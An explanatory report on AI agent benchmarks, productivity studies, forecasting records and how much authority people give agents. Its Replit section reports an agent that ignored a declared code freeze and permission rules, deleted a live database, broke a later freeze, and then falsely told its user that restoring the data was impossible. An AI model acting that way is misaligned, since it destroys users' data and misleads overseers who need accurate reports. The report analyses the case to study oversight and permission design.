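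The researchers took this as evidence that more spending does not reliably improve an agent's work. That is fair for the systems they tested, but a better model can succeed where a larger budget fails. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 also scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3, months before GPT-6 Astra almost completed it. Later models are better at operating ordinary software, which many assignments require. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, at about 40 minutes a task, compared with 65.7% at about 75 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. The launch results of Agents' Last Exam are best read as a record of what agents could do in mid-2026.

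Researchers disagree about which occupations such a test should cover. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, criticise Agents' Last Exam and OpenAI's GDPval for choosing fields by their share of the economy or from an official list of occupations. They argue that many tasks will never justify the price of the strongest models, so benchmarks meant to track those models should cover the fields where the models will matter most. Their benchmark, GDPx, has 206 tasks in 11 fields, including chip design, cybersecurity, finance and biology, and deliberately omits government and real estate.

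The choice affects which model looks best. GPT-6.2 Astra came first on GDPx despite doing badly at software engineering, but Fable 5.2 was far ahead of it in Epoch's tests. Both results can be correct because the tests cover different work. For a company that designs chips, GDPx is probably the better guide. But the average score across those 11 fields would be a poor estimate of how much of the economy's work agents can do, since Kan and colleagues chose the fields for their value to the most advanced models.

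An office worker has to handle several demands that change during the day, whereas even a long assignment usually has one goal. ORGWorld tests agents in simulated nine-hour workdays, where they must manage changing responsibilities and follow an organisation's rules without constant direction. Fable 5.2 completed 69.6% of the days and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon 55.4%, while 13 of the other 16 models completed fewer than 20%, according to EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026). With differences this large, a statement about what "AI agents" can do in an office means little unless it names the model. A simulated office also has the same faults as a simulated shop, since its designers decided in advance what could go wrong.

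### When people check the work

All these tests measure what agents do alone. An agent can save time long before it is good enough for that, as long as someone can check its work quickly. Suppose a project takes a person ten hours, checking the agent's version takes two, and the person has to start again from nothing if it fails. With a success rate of p, the average time is

2 + 10(1 − p) hours.

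Using the agent saves time only if p is above 20%. At the Remote Labor Index's mid-2026 rate of 4.17%, the project would take 11.6 hours on average, longer than without the agent. At 41.3%, it would take 7.9 hours. An agent can therefore become worth using while still failing at most projects. If checking took seven hours, even the higher success rate would not save time, so work that is hard to judge benefits less.

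### Measuring whether AI saves time

In METR's first trial of this question, between February and June 2025, experienced programmers worked on open-source projects they knew well, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI for each task. Tasks with AI took 19% longer (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%), but the programmers estimated afterwards that AI had made them about 20% faster. The slowdown is now mainly of historical interest because the AI tools of early 2025 are long out of date, but the programmers' mistaken estimates are still a reason to distrust surveys in which people report how much time AI saves them.

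METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 programmers, ten of them from the original group, and more than 800 tasks. For those ten, tasks with AI took an estimated 18% less time, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. For the new recruits, they took an estimated 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. METR (2026) considers these estimates unreliable and thinks they probably understate the time saved, because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. One participant finished none of the tasks for which the trial forbade AI.

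Suppose a programmer has ten tasks that each take ten hours, and AI halves the time for five of them and makes no difference to the rest. AI saves her 25 hours out of 100. If she submits only the five tasks where it makes no difference, the trial will measure no savings. METR had cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people choosier. Programmers who ran several agents at once also found it hard to say how long each task had taken.

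Saving time does not always add value, because people may use AI for tasks that suit it but would not have been worth doing by hand. A programmer who builds a dashboard in one hour instead of ten has worked ten times as fast, but the company gains nothing if nobody needed the dashboard. In a survey published in May, METR (2026) therefore asked separately about speed and about value, meaning what "you, your team or your leadership would find valuable". This is another case of construct validity, because an accurate study of speed can still mislead a manager who wants to know about output. METR also examined 5,305 records of its own technical staff's work with a coding agent to see whether such records could at least set an upper limit on the gain.

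Most jobs also contain work that AI doesn't speed up. If it makes a share f of a job s times faster and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

1 / (1 − f + f/s).

If a programmer spends 40% of her time writing code, an agent that writes it ten times faster speeds up her whole job by a factor of only about 1.6. Even if the agent wrote code instantly, the factor would rise only to about 1.7. Larger gains have to come from speeding up the meetings, decisions and reviews that coding benchmarks leave out.

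By November 2026 METR was trying a study design that avoids the problem of people choosing their own tasks. In the pilot, described in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), every participant had eight hours to speed up the same script, which fine-tunes a model (trains it further for a particular purpose). METR randomly assigned each person to Claude Opus 4.6 or Claude Fable 5. People with Fable 5 were about 1.8 times as fast, needing about 4.4 hours to reach the result that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight.

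The difference is striking because Anthropic released these two models only about four months apart. But the pilot had no group without AI, so it measures the gain from a newer model, not the whole gain from AI. It also has the same limitation as earlier tests because the task was fixed. A computer can measure running time, and METR had already decided that the script was worth improving.

METR has also tried to measure AI's effect on an entire organisation. Over 11 weeks between August and October 2026, a small team studied internal data at Anthropic and interviewed about 15 employees. The team's main estimate, reported in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), was that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace. Faster growth in computing power did not explain the change, and the team tentatively attributed about 80% of it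 to help from AI.

The estimate is rough, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the team analysed the benchmarks. It falls to 1.4 if the analysis includes other companies' models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the team had found most informative, so outsiders cannot check much of the estimate. The estimate also measures Anthropic's progress by benchmark scores, so it would be too high if the company had become quicker at raising those scores than at making its models more useful.

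### A lasting difference or a lag of months

The gap between agents' test scores and their ability to do whole jobs could reflect a lasting difference between benchmark tasks and jobs. A benchmark task comes with a goal and a way to recognise success, while much of a job consists of working out both. On this view, agents will master whatever developers can specify and score, and people will keep deciding what is worth doing and whether the result is good.

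METR's capability update of November 2026 offers some support for this. Kinniment and colleagues included tasks that required judgement as well as the coding tasks used to calculate METR's time horizons. In one, models designed new AI tests for METR, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In another, models marked philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who worked on the Princeton reliability study, said he was not surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks.

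*Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Mollick, 2026) gives an example of such a weakness. Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship, asked Fable 5.2 to recreate a famously hard literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941, and to make it enjoyable. The model read Auden's published criticism, built a website covering 35 major works and had other agents check the facts. Mollick found no major errors and thought the project would have taken people months. But the first version was a joyless fifteen-week course with tests, and the second was a childish game about ringing bells. Fable corrected each fault within minutes of being told about it, but had not identified any itself. Mollick was unsure whether to blame the model's taste or his own instructions.

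The other reading is that progress on whole jobs lags behind progress on tests. Long, messy projects demand more of an agent than short, tidy ones, so scores on them start to rise later, but the same improvements eventually raise both. The Remote Labor Index is the best evidence for this. It was built to resist the shortcuts of ordinary benchmarks, yet the best score still rose from 4% to 41% between two models that Anthropic released about nine months apart. Fable's average in Epoch's tests rose from 65% to about 82% between versions 5.1 and 5.2, although OpenAI's leading model stayed at 65%. If AI is speeding up AI research as much as METR estimates, the lag could also shrink.

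The two readings lead to different forecasts for the end of 2027.

| | If the difference lasts | If it is a lag of months |
|---|---|---|
| **Remote Labor Index** | Levels off once agents can do the projects with clear briefs | Rises above 90% |
| **Epoch's tasks** | Average scores rise, but almost no task meets the employee standard | Agents meet the standard on several of the present tasks |
| **Agents' Last Exam, hardest group** | Stays far below the overall score | Follows the overall score upwards |
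| **METR's judgement tasks** | Staff still find almost no AI-designed tests useful | Staff start to use some of them |

The 90% figure comes from extending the recent trend. Between Opus 4.6 and Fable 5.2, the odds of success on the Remote Labor Index grew about sixteenfold, from 0.043 to 0.70. Another sixteenfold increase would bring them to about 11, or a success rate of 92%. But the trend is based on only two models, and the last projects may be much harder than the first. A score of 70% would therefore still fit a lag better than a lasting difference.

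The evidence from 2026 suggests a lag rather than a barrier for work that starts with a brief and ends with a product. Scores were low in late 2025 but reached 41% a year later, which people who thought agents lacked something fundamental would not have predicted. The evidence on judgement is thinner. METR's result, with no useful designs at all, does not prove there is a barrier, because "useful to METR" is an all-or-nothing standard like the one in the Remote Labor Index, and a score near zero on such a standard shows little about how close an agent is to meeting it. A better reason to expect slow progress is that developers have no quick way to score judgement, though they may find one, for example by collecting experts' comments on agents' work.

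How researchers build tests could make a temporary gap look permanent. They design new benchmarks around what current models cannot do and retire tasks that models have learned, as Epoch did with its charts. As a result, agents will always do badly on some recent test, even if they master every test within a year. To avoid this, evaluators can keep the tasks that agents pass and report what share of a fixed list of tasks agents have mastered.

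Neither forecast covers the parts of a job that all these tests omit. Mollick points out that using a computer is only one task among many in most jobs, which also involve other people and the physical world. He also asked Fable 5.2 to start a business that would earn $20,000 a year for 20 minutes of his time a month. It considered 22 ideas, read the public agendas of 201 local governments and planned a newsletter to tell equipment sellers about upcoming public projects. The plan would have impressed Mollick if a team of his MBA students had submitted it. He stopped the experiment before the business opened because he feared it would take customers' money without giving them something good in return.

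## How people have predicted machine autonomy

Any forecast of what machines will do by themselves starts from someone's picture of a system that does not exist yet. David Woods and Sidney Dekker, who study how people work with complex technology, called this the "envisioned world problem" in *Anticipating the Effects of Technological Change* (2000). They described four weaknesses that such pictures tend to share: plurality, underspecification, ungroundedness and overconfidence.

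### The envisioned world problem

One example was "free flight", a 1990s proposal for air traffic control in which aircraft would choose their own routes and controllers would step in only when something went wrong.

Plurality means that people imagine different versions of the same future system. An airline might picture shorter routes and lower fuel bills, while a controller pictures a screen full of aircraft that no longer follow predictable paths. Each version is also underspecified, leaving out much of what working in the new system would involve. Free flight made controllers responsible for exceptions but did not specify how they would recognise one in time.

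A prediction is ungrounded if it ignores or contradicts the evidence about similar changes in the past. Free flight's supporters expected controllers to have less to do. In his 2015 slides, Woods contrasts the usual claim that automation "offloads work" with operators' experience of new kinds of mental work, which often arrive at the worst moment. Woods and Dekker use "overconfidence" to mean the belief that a new system will have the predicted effects and no others. An airline could correctly predict free flight's effect on fuel use and still fail to foresee the controllers' difficulties.

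Dekker and Woods had looked for those difficulties in an experiment published in 1999. They taught working controllers, pilots and airline dispatchers the rules of the future system, then gave them imaginary incidents to resolve together. The controllers had trouble justifying an early intervention, which also added to their workload, but if they waited, they had little time to take over. An automatic warning would have the same problem, because any threshold its designers chose would be too early or too late. The participants were still reacting to a description, so the method is still subject to the envisioned world problem, but it had them work through particular decisions rather than respond to a vague picture of the system.

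The same weaknesses can make a forecast too pessimistic. When Bar-Hillel declared high-quality machine translation impossible, he was picturing a machine with a hand-written encyclopaedia and was sure no other kind would work.

### Famous predictions and typical ones

Some early AI researchers made predictions with deadlines.

| Made in | Prediction | Deadline | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1958 | Herbert Simon and Allen Newell: a computer will be world chess champion | 1968 | A computer beat the champion in 1997 |
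| 1965 | Simon: machines will be able to do any work a person can do | 1985 | Still unmet in 2026 |
| 1967 | Marvin Minsky: the problem of creating AI will be "substantially" solved | "Within a generation" | Too vague to score |
| 1970 | Minsky, as quoted in *Life* magazine: a machine will have the general intelligence of an average person | 1973 to 1978 | Unmet; Minsky said *Life* had misquoted him |

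Simon and Newell correctly predicted that a computer would win at chess, but the date they gave was 29 years too early. Simon's prediction about work was much further off, partly because it covered every job.

People remember these predictions because they were bold, so they are a poor guide to what most researchers believed. When the British AI researcher Donald Michie surveyed computer scientists in the early 1970s, most thought human-level AI would not arrive by 2014.

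In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) studied 257 predictions made since 1950. They found 95 that gave a date for human-level AI and reduced each to a single year, using the midpoint of any range. Gaps of fifty years between the predicted dates were common. About a third of the predictions placed human-level AI 16 to 25 years ahead. The pattern was similar among the 15 predictions whose dates had already passed, so earlier forecasters had also tended to expect human-level AI in about twenty years.

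One popular explanation was that forecasters expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from death. Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 predictions, and only 12 of these fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death. They preferred the simpler explanation that experts forecast well when they get quick feedback on repeated, predictable problems, and that people predicting human-level AI get almost no feedback.

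Armstrong and Sotala's best-known finding, that experts predicted no differently from non-experts, was a mistake. *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (Grace, 2016) showed that they had misread a column in their spreadsheet. The column recorded whether a prediction rested on expert authority, not whether the forecaster was an expert, and some people appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala agreed, and Armstrong then compared the predictions grouped by the forecasters' actual backgrounds.

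| Forecasters | Expected AI in 10 to 25 years | Expected AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers on general AI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

The groups are small, but the differences between them are large. Researchers working on general AI were the most optimistic, perhaps because people who think a goal is close are more likely to work on it. Most other AI researchers did not share the habit of predicting that general AI was twenty years away.

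### Whether the date keeps receding

In a large 2016 survey of AI researchers, the median forecast gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task by 2061, which was 45 years away. By 2023 the median date was 2047, 24 years away. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) leaves open whether researchers were responding to real progress or falling back on the old habit of predicting "twenty years". The habit alone would not explain why the date moved 14 years earlier, since a forecast that is always twenty years away moves one year later every year. However, 24 years is within the range that forecasters have traditionally given.

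Survey forecasts also shift over time. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports that when researchers from the 2016 survey answered again in 2019, their combined date had moved from 2062 to 2076. Wording affects the answers even more. The 2023 survey, described in VentureBeat's *Survey says there’s a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks*, asked some questions about tasks and others about occupations. Researchers gave 2047 as the date by which machines would have an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people, but 2116 for the full automation of every occupation. Since occupations consist of tasks, the 69-year gap suggests that researchers pictured different things when answering the two questions.

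### Forecasts that were too low

Questions about specific results within a few years are easier to score. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament with 169 participants. Some were experts in the subjects covered, and others were "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares their predictions with the outcomes of the first 38 questions. The table gives the average probability each group had assigned to what happened in AI.

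| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (questions on academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The same improvement in language models produced all four results, so they are not independent. The participants were not simply cautious about technology, because they overestimated carbon removal. Superforecasters expected machines to be removing 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and experts expected 0.60 million, but the true figure was 0.01 million. Across all the questions, individual forecasters failed to beat a simple program that extended the current trend.

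Mathematics produced the largest errors. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a problem of the Millennium Prize kind was about 2054 (Todd, 2026, *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). A year later, the median expert in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help solve such a problem by 2040. OpenAI's proof on the Navier–Stokes equations, one of the Millennium Prize problems, came in September 2026. In 2012, Armstrong and Sotala had used another of these problems, the Riemann hypothesis, to illustrate how hard it is to predict when someone will have a new idea.

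Todd, who writes about AI forecasting, had given AI a 7% chance of solving such a problem by the end of 2027. He had expected a wider gap between hard problems with known answers and problems that need a new insight. On FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard problems with known answers, he predicted a score of 32% by the end of 2026, but models reached 40% a year early and 94% by September 2026.

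He gives two reasons for these low forecasts. AI had started to improve faster in 2024, and he was unsure whether this would last, so he predicted something halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misjudged how benchmark scores rise. For a score p, the odds of a correct answer are

p / (1 − p).

Raising a score from 2% to 4% roughly doubles the odds, as does raising it from 10% to 20%. If the odds double every three months, a score of 2% rises to only 14% after nine months but reaches 72% after 21 months. A forecaster who thinks in percentage points will see little progress at first and then be surprised by how fast the score rises.

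Todd's title overstates how general the error was. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scored predictions for the end of 2025 from 421 people, most of whom were early in their careers and expected rapid progress. Their median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. They underestimated the result on Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks (62% forecast, 82% actual), and overestimated it on SWE-Bench Verified, a programming benchmark (88% forecast, 80.9% actual).

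The forecasters did worse on effects outside the laboratory. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion, but it was $30.4 billion. Many had assumed revenue would double or triple in a year, but it grew almost fivefold. They also expected 2% of Americans to name computers or technological change as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did. Epoch AI suggests the forecasters did worse here because they had less good data to extrapolate from.

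### How one group changed its mind

The AI Futures Project, a research group, publishes detailed forecasts and revises them in public. Its scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, describes AI taking over AI research during 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as in the scenario, and they later revised that figure to about 75%. Programming scores rose more slowly than they expected, though OpenAI's revenue grew slightly faster.

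By early 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an AI that could replace a company's human programmers was late 2029. In April he moved it to mid-2028, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead made only slight changes and said they felt somewhat more confident (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026).

Less than three months later, they moved their forecasts substantially earlier. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) predicts that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. This milestone is reached when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had given only even odds of reaching it before 2029.

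Their main reason was METR's study of Anthropic. According to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report, METR estimated that benchmark scores were rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Combined with METR's guess that AI was responsible for about 80% of the increase, this implies that AI had made progress faster by a factor of about

1 + 0.8 × (1.9 − 1) ≈ 1.7.

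Kokotajlo's own model had given less than a 4% chance of a factor that high by November 2026.

The result depends heavily on both inputs. The factor would be about 1.4 if AI accounted for only 40% of the increase, and about 1.3 with METR's lower estimate of 1.4 for the overall speed-up, which includes other companies' models.

Lifland and colleagues extrapolated several other trends, including engineers' reports of how much AI speeds up their work and Anthropic's figures on the share of its research done by AI. Most of the resulting forecasts fell between mid-2027 and mid-2028. Several of the methods use data from the same company, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears. The group's model overestimated progress in 2025 and then, if METR is right, underestimated it in late 2026. It will not be clear until the end of 2027 whether the new forecast is better.

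### Money, publicity and the AI effect

Research funding can reward overestimates. The roboticist Hans Moravec told the writer Daniel Crevier that researchers in the 1970s had promised DARPA far too much. When they fell short, they felt unable to promise less in their next proposal, so they promised more.

Disappointed sponsors eventually withdrew, causing "AI winters", periods of low funding and interest. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill wrote a report for the British government criticising the field's results, and Britain closed down much of its university research on AI. DARPA also cut its support in the mid-1970s. A second winter began in the late 1980s, when expert systems disappointed their buyers and the market collapsed for the specialised computers that ran many of them. The winters delayed progress, so some earlier predictions may have failed partly because the money ran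 out.

The boldest claims then get the most publicity. If 100 researchers give dates for some achievement and newspapers quote the five earliest, readers will remember the field as wildly optimistic, even if the median date was about right. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) has this problem, because it deliberately collects the "loudest" predictions. Of the five it has settled, it counts four as failures. One is Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's prediction that AI would be writing 90% of code by late 2025. This was wrong for programmers in general, but it came true about a year late at Anthropic, where AI was writing more than 90% of the company's code by September 2026, according to a company filing. Todd thinks such delays are typical, and that anyone who read AI leaders' "six months" as six to eighteen months would have done well.

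The "AI effect" also distorts the record. Once a machine can do something, people tend to stop regarding it as a sign of intelligence. The computer scientist Larry Tesler defined intelligence as whatever machines haven't done yet, and by that definition machines can never become intelligent. Chess was once a leading test of machine intelligence, but after Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, many people described what the program did as mere calculation.

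People sometimes have good reasons for changing a test of machine ability. They had assumed that a chess champion would need broad intelligence, but a program won without it. Dropping chess as a test of general ability was therefore reasonable, though anyone who had predicted that a computer would win still deserves credit.

Forecasters can interpret vague predictions in their own favour. *AI 2027* predicted that in 2025 AI systems would "function more like employees", and Lifland and Kokotajlo judged this part of their scenario fairly accurate. AI Forecast Ledger marked a similar prediction by OpenAI's Sam Altman, that agents would join the workforce in 2025, as a failure. Neither prediction specified how many agents there had to be, what work they had to do, or how much supervision they could have.

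Forecasters can avoid these disputes by writing the test down in advance. The 2022 tournament did this for "artificial general intelligence" by asking whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that it existed by 2030. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. The question will have a clear answer, although Bostrom could change his standard before then.

### Whether past disappointment is evidence

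Sceptics often argue from base rates, meaning how often similar predictions have come true. Armstrong and Sotala's collection contained 15 predictions of human-level AI whose dates had passed, and all 15 had failed. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard way of estimating a probability from a short record, gives the next attempt after n failures and no successes a chance of

1 / (n + 2).

After 15 failures, that is 1/17, or about 6%.

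The calculation treats the predictions as separate trials, but they all concern the same event. Until human-level AI arrives, every prediction whose date has passed will have failed, whether AI is one year away or a hundred. The failures are therefore good evidence that the forecasters could not tell when it would arrive, but much weaker evidence that it is still far off. If experts are equally likely to say "soon" whether AI is near or far, their optimism is not evidence of either, and a listener should look for other evidence.

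The estimate also depends on which predictions count as similar. Forecasts of benchmark scores since 2022 have erred most often by being too low. A sceptic can reply that the right comparison is with promises about unsupervised work, such as driverless cars by 2020, rather than with forecasts of test scores.

Some people think the present is different because the methods have changed. Armstrong and Sotala distinguish "grind", steady work that money can buy, from insight, and argue that only grind is reasonably predictable. The early programs needed new ideas for almost every task. Since then, one family of methods has improved on many tasks as engineers added data and computing power, which looks much more like grind. Forecasters also now get frequent feedback from new results, which Armstrong and Sotala considered essential for good judgement.

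The reply that the methods are different this time needs evidence, because enthusiasts have said so in every period. Woods's slides date the slogan "A little more technology will be enough, this time" to 1984 and pair it with expert systems, cockpit automation and later waves of technology. In 2026 there is some evidence, including the rise in FrontierMath scores and the jump on the Remote Labor Index, and it is enough to reject the argument that AI will stall because it stalled in the 1970s.

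Trends in test scores are less useful for predicting when machines will be able to work unsupervised than for predicting future scores. Driverless cars used modern neural networks and still took years longer than their developers had promised. To predict unsupervised work, a forecaster also has to estimate how long developers will take to make a system reliable and to find out what goes wrong in use. There are few long records of how quickly developers do either, so these forecasts should have much wider margins of error than forecasts of test scores.

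## How much authority people hand over

How much machines do unsupervised depends partly on what people let them do. A company can require someone to approve every step taken by an agent that could work alone for hours, or leave a much weaker agent alone with customer records. The diagram of over-trust and under-reliance shows both mistakes, and by 2026 there was some evidence of how often people make each.

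### What users let a coding agent do

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) used two datasets. One came from Claude Code, the company's programming agent, which edits files and runs commands on a user's computer. Anthropic could follow Claude Code sessions from start to finish. The other was a sample of 998,481 actions by agents that customers had built on Anthropic's models. This sample covered more kinds of work, but Anthropic could not link the actions into sessions. To protect privacy, a Claude model classified the records, and the researchers did not read them.

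The study divides Claude Code sessions into turns, each of which starts when the agent begins work and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in 1,000 exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. It then fell somewhat, which Anthropic suggests was because new users had joined and others had returned from holiday projects to more limited tasks at work.

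At the time, Claude Code asked for permission before each action unless the user changed the settings. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while those with about 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

These figures may overstate how much individuals change with experience. The approval data cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by the time of the study had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have been more trusting from the start, and people who were disappointed with the agent may have stopped using it.

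In the sample of customers' agents, 80% of actions came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and a person seemed to be involved in 73%. The 73% figure is probably too high, because the classifier sometimes wrongly labeled actions as involving a person. People were involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but 67% on complex ones.

Only 0.8% of actions appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an e-mail to a customer. This is a share of actions, not of tasks. If irreversible actions were spread evenly, the chance that a run of 100 actions contained at least one would be

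1 − 0.992¹⁰⁰ ≈ 55%.

In practice they probably cluster in certain kinds of work, so many long runs will contain none and others will contain several.

A later Anthropic paper, *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and when it was finished, but only 20% of the decisions about how to carry out the work. Each prompt set off about ten actions, or about 16 when the agent also made most of the planning decisions.

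By the summer many users had stopped approving individual commands. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that a quarter of interactive sessions began in a mode that skips permission requests, and that 62% of users had at some point either used that mode or told the agent to stop asking about certain kinds of command. In August Anthropic began making an automated check the default on several plans, so that software decides which actions may go ahead.

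### The claim of a deployment overhang

Anthropic concluded in February that there was a "deployment overhang", meaning that models could handle more autonomy than people gave them. Its best-known evidence compares METR's time horizon for Claude Opus 4.5 with the length of Claude Code turns. METR had estimated that the model had a 50% chance of completing tasks of nearly five hours, while the 99.9th percentile turn lasted about 42 minutes.

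The two numbers measure different things, since METR counts human working time and Anthropic counts the agent's. If an agent finishes a five-hour job in half an hour, its user has given it authority over five hours' worth of human work, but Anthropic's measure records only half an hour. Anthropic states that the measures are not directly comparable and, in a footnote, that it does not try to reason across them. In the main text, it nevertheless concludes that together they suggest people give models less freedom than the models can handle.

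A 50% success rate is also a poor standard for deciding how much to delegate. METR's first estimate of the same model's 80% horizon was 27 minutes, so a user who wanted it to succeed four times out of five had good reason to limit each task to less than half an hour of human work. Failures on METR's tasks also had no real consequences.

Anthropic's other evidence is that the longest turns grew steadily, without jumping when a new model came out. We would expect jumps if only the models' ability mattered, so the steady rise suggests that habits and product changes also played a part. But users who slowly learn what an agent can do may be extending its authority at the right pace, so the trend cannot show that they were giving it too little.

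Anthropic's figures on its own staff are also consistent with people matching their supervision to the agent's ability. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on the staff's hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3.

Anthropic also sells the product, and customers who delegate more will usually buy more. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* notes that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and OpenAI have made similar arguments. No independent group has adequately tested the claim, though the companies' commercial interest does not make it false. A good test would randomly assign users to give their agents more or less freedom on similar tasks, then compare the time saved with the damage done.

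An overhang is still plausible for programming. Models improved greatly during 2026, and a person who set an agent's permissions in January may not have reconsidered them since. An overhang in other fields is harder to judge. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the actions in Anthropic's sample, and no other field accounted for more than a few per cent. Low use in medicine or finance could be a missed opportunity or sensible caution about work that is hard to check.

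### The database that Replit's agent deleted

An average can also hide serious cases of over-trust. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was building an app with Replit, a service that builds software from users' descriptions. About nine days in, Replit's agent deleted the live database. According to SaaStr, the database held records on 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies.

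Lemkin had declared a freeze on changes and, by his count, told the agent eleven times in capital letters not to make any. According to heise online's *Artificial intelligence*, a file of standing instructions also required the agent to show every proposed change and get permission first. The agent ran a database command anyway after a query seemed to show the database was empty.

Replit's agent was able to delete Lemkin's live data because Replit used one database for previews, testing and the live app, and the agent had direct access to it. Lemkin had assumed that the live data were separate. The freeze was only an instruction to the agent, and nothing in the system enforced it. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025) reports that when Lemkin tried another freeze two days after reporting the deletion, the agent broke it within seconds.

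Afterwards the agent told Lemkin that he could not restore the data. He believed it at first, then tried the restore function, which worked. The Stack notes that Replit had already documented that this function covered database changes. Lemkin told Fortune (2025) that he would have challenged the agent's statement if he had known what he had since learned. So he over-trusted the agent twice, first with his data and then for information about the damage.

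Many reports repeated the agent's explanation that it had "panicked". This explanation is weak evidence of what went wrong, since the agent was mistaken about the backups. The cause people could fix was the agent's access to live data. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and announced separate databases for development and live use, better restore tools, and a mode in which the agent can plan but not change anything. The restore tools depend on the user noticing a problem and the planning mode on the user choosing it, while separate databases protect the live data even when the agent ignores its instructions.

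The damage was limited. heise online describes the product as a demonstration app, although the data were real, and puts the loss at about 100 hours of work. The case shows that the authority a person means to give an agent can differ from what the software allows. Lemkin meant to give the agent no authority during the freeze, but it was still able to delete everything. A single case can't show how common such failures are.

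Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, found similar uncertainty among professionals. They interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more. Most based their understanding of an agent on what they could see, such as its output and the changes it made, and were less sure what it did with data in the background. They were comfortable with limited, low-risk access but much warier of destructive actions or access to sensitive data. The researchers recommend that permission systems distinguish what an agent is able to do from what its user intended it to do.

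People also approve actions that go beyond what they asked for. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), people without software backgrounds supervised a simulated day of an agent's work. Some set a standing rule for each type of consequence, such as spending money or deleting files. Others judged each action as it came up, or had a model review it. Salerno and colleagues report that across all 113 participants, the standing rules blocked less overreach than either alternative, and a person had explicitly approved most of the overreaching actions.

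### The work that automation leaves behind

Supervising a machine can be harder than doing the work by hand. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) explained why, using examples from chemical plants and aircraft cockpits. Engineers automated a process because they considered human operators unreliable. They then left the operators the tasks they could not automate, and asked them to watch the machine and take over if it failed.

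People are bad at watching for rare events. Bainbridge cites experiments showing that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens. An alarm can monitor the display instead, but then somebody has to notice if the alarm fails. Having operators keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. An automatic controller may also hide a growing fault by compensating for it until the fault is too large to control. If a computer makes decisions faster than a person can and uses more information, the person cannot check each one as it happens.

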